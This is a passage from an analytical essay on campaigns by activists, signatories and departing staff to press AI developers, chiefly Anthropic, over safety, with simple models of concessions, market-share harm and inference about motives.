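The signatories threatened Anthropic's standing with investors, employees and the public by urging people to reject what they called its attempt to amass power. Unlike the activist in Baron and Diermeier's model, they named no concession that would satisfy them. They might have struggled to agree on one, because they included both campaigners for a pause and accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible.

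The share sale went ahead. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by November 24. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading and demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company wanted to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

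*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Amodei had responded in October to a more specific list of complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress that it later walked back and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He defended the changes to its pause policy as necessary for flexibility and its huge computing deals as ordinary business.

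This fits the prediction that a mission-driven developer will concede most readily on issues that don't affect its place in the race. But a developer loses little by admitting mistakes, and a profit maximizer would have defended the computing deals too.

### When staff leave

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some key employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe.

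In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading developer to invest too little in safety. He had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join the evaluation group METR.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement and that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The timing suggests the resignation may have had some influence. But until someone enforces an industry-wide slowdown, a developer gives up little by calling for one.

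The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, then urged safety-minded staff to quit. He argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. (Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that is looking for such people.)

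Staff can only bargain by threatening to leave if they would stay once the company gave in. OpenAI's employees could do this in 2023 because they were willing to stay if the board reinstated Altman. Coxon had already left, and Bengio named no concession that should persuade people to stay, so neither offered a company a deal.

Departures also change the makeup of the remaining staff. If 50 of a team's 100 members are safety-minded and half of those leave, their share falls from 50 to 33 percent, and managers face less pressure from staff. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so a general call to leave may hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

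People who leave AI developers can still influence them from outside. Benton's new employer may be better able to test Anthropic's models with someone who knows how the company works. Anthropic began when seven employees left OpenAI, mainly because they didn't trust its leaders on safety. Their departure gave OpenAI a more safety-minded competitor, but it also added another company to the AI race.

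### Whether to press the more careful developer

Activists have several reasons to press the developer that seems to care most about safety. One is that it may be more responsive, since its leaders already agree there is a problem. Amodei's long reply to Calvin is some evidence of this. But a developer that is ready to discuss criticism isn't necessarily ready to concede, and an activist who wants a unilateral halt may find a sincere developer harder to move than a cynical one.

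A mission-driven developer's promises also give critics a standard to judge it by. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2026) argues that a company that takes on the job of building superintelligence must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that make the job seem necessary. The argument has force against Anthropic because its leaders say others will build the technology anyway. A profit-driven developer can give critics a standard too, as Google did by signing the 2024 commitments. But if critics punish every broken promise, developers have a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

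When one developer makes a concession, others may make it too. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks. If Anthropic is right about a "race to the top", in which developers adopt each other's safety practices, a concession from Anthropic is worth more than its direct effect. But companies can also copy a retreat, and Anthropic's rivals may have been responding more to governments than to Anthropic.

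However, pressing the careful developer penalizes good conduct. If each improvement brings a new demand, the developer faces a hold-up problem and has a reason not to improve. Critics can reduce this penalty by also pressing the developer's rivals and by crediting good conduct. The Future of Life Institute's index makes this easier by ranking the companies together.

Many of Anthropic's critics don't think it deserves the credit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If they are right, Anthropic's reputation for safety adds to the danger by helping it attract money and staff. Mowshowitz takes a middle view, that a company can be the best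 of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

Pressure on a careful developer might also help its less careful rivals. Suppose the careful developer has 40 percent of the market and causes 1 unit of harm per percentage point of market share, while its rivals have the other 60 percent and cause 2 units per point. Total harm is 160 units. If a campaign persuades the careful developer to cut its harm per point by a tenth, but 5 points of market share move to its rivals, total harm rises to 161.5. If only 1 point moves, total harm falls to 157.1. This objection to pressure is therefore much stronger against a demand for a unilateral halt, which could make a developer lose most of its lead, than against a demand for testing.

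If activists target the developers that listen to them, developers may also learn to appear unyielding. OpenAI's subpoenas could have discouraged critics whatever their legal purpose, and a developer that sees Anthropic criticized after answering its critics at length may conclude that silence is safer. Appearing unyielding has drawbacks too, and an activist can make it less attractive by promising to leave a developer alone once it concedes. But nobody can make that promise on behalf of PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety and more than 1,000 signatories who disagree about most things.

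### Inferring motive from a few cases

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost, including strict filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the cost was substantial. But Amodei himself pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each step. For example, strict filters also protect the company from blame.

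A few ambiguous acts are weak evidence of a developer's motives. If a mission-driven developer would take a given action with probability 0.8 and a profit-driven one with probability 0.6, seeing that action raises an observer's confidence that the mission is sincere from 50 percent to 57 percent. Three such acts raise it to 70 percent only if they are independent, which is unlikely when the same executives take them in the same year.

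The campaigns against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are hard to compare because the demand, the threat and the company all differed. OpenAI faced a legal threat over its structure, Google faced bad publicity over a late report, and Anthropic faced an attack on its reputation with no terms attached. Any of these differences could explain why the outcomes varied.

Activists could learn more by making the same demand of every developer, backed by the same mild threat. They might ask each company to let the same outside testers examine its next model before release, then publish each company's answer. If only the mission-driven developers agreed, that would be some evidence that they act from conviction, though a developer that markets itself on safety would also have a commercial reason to agree.
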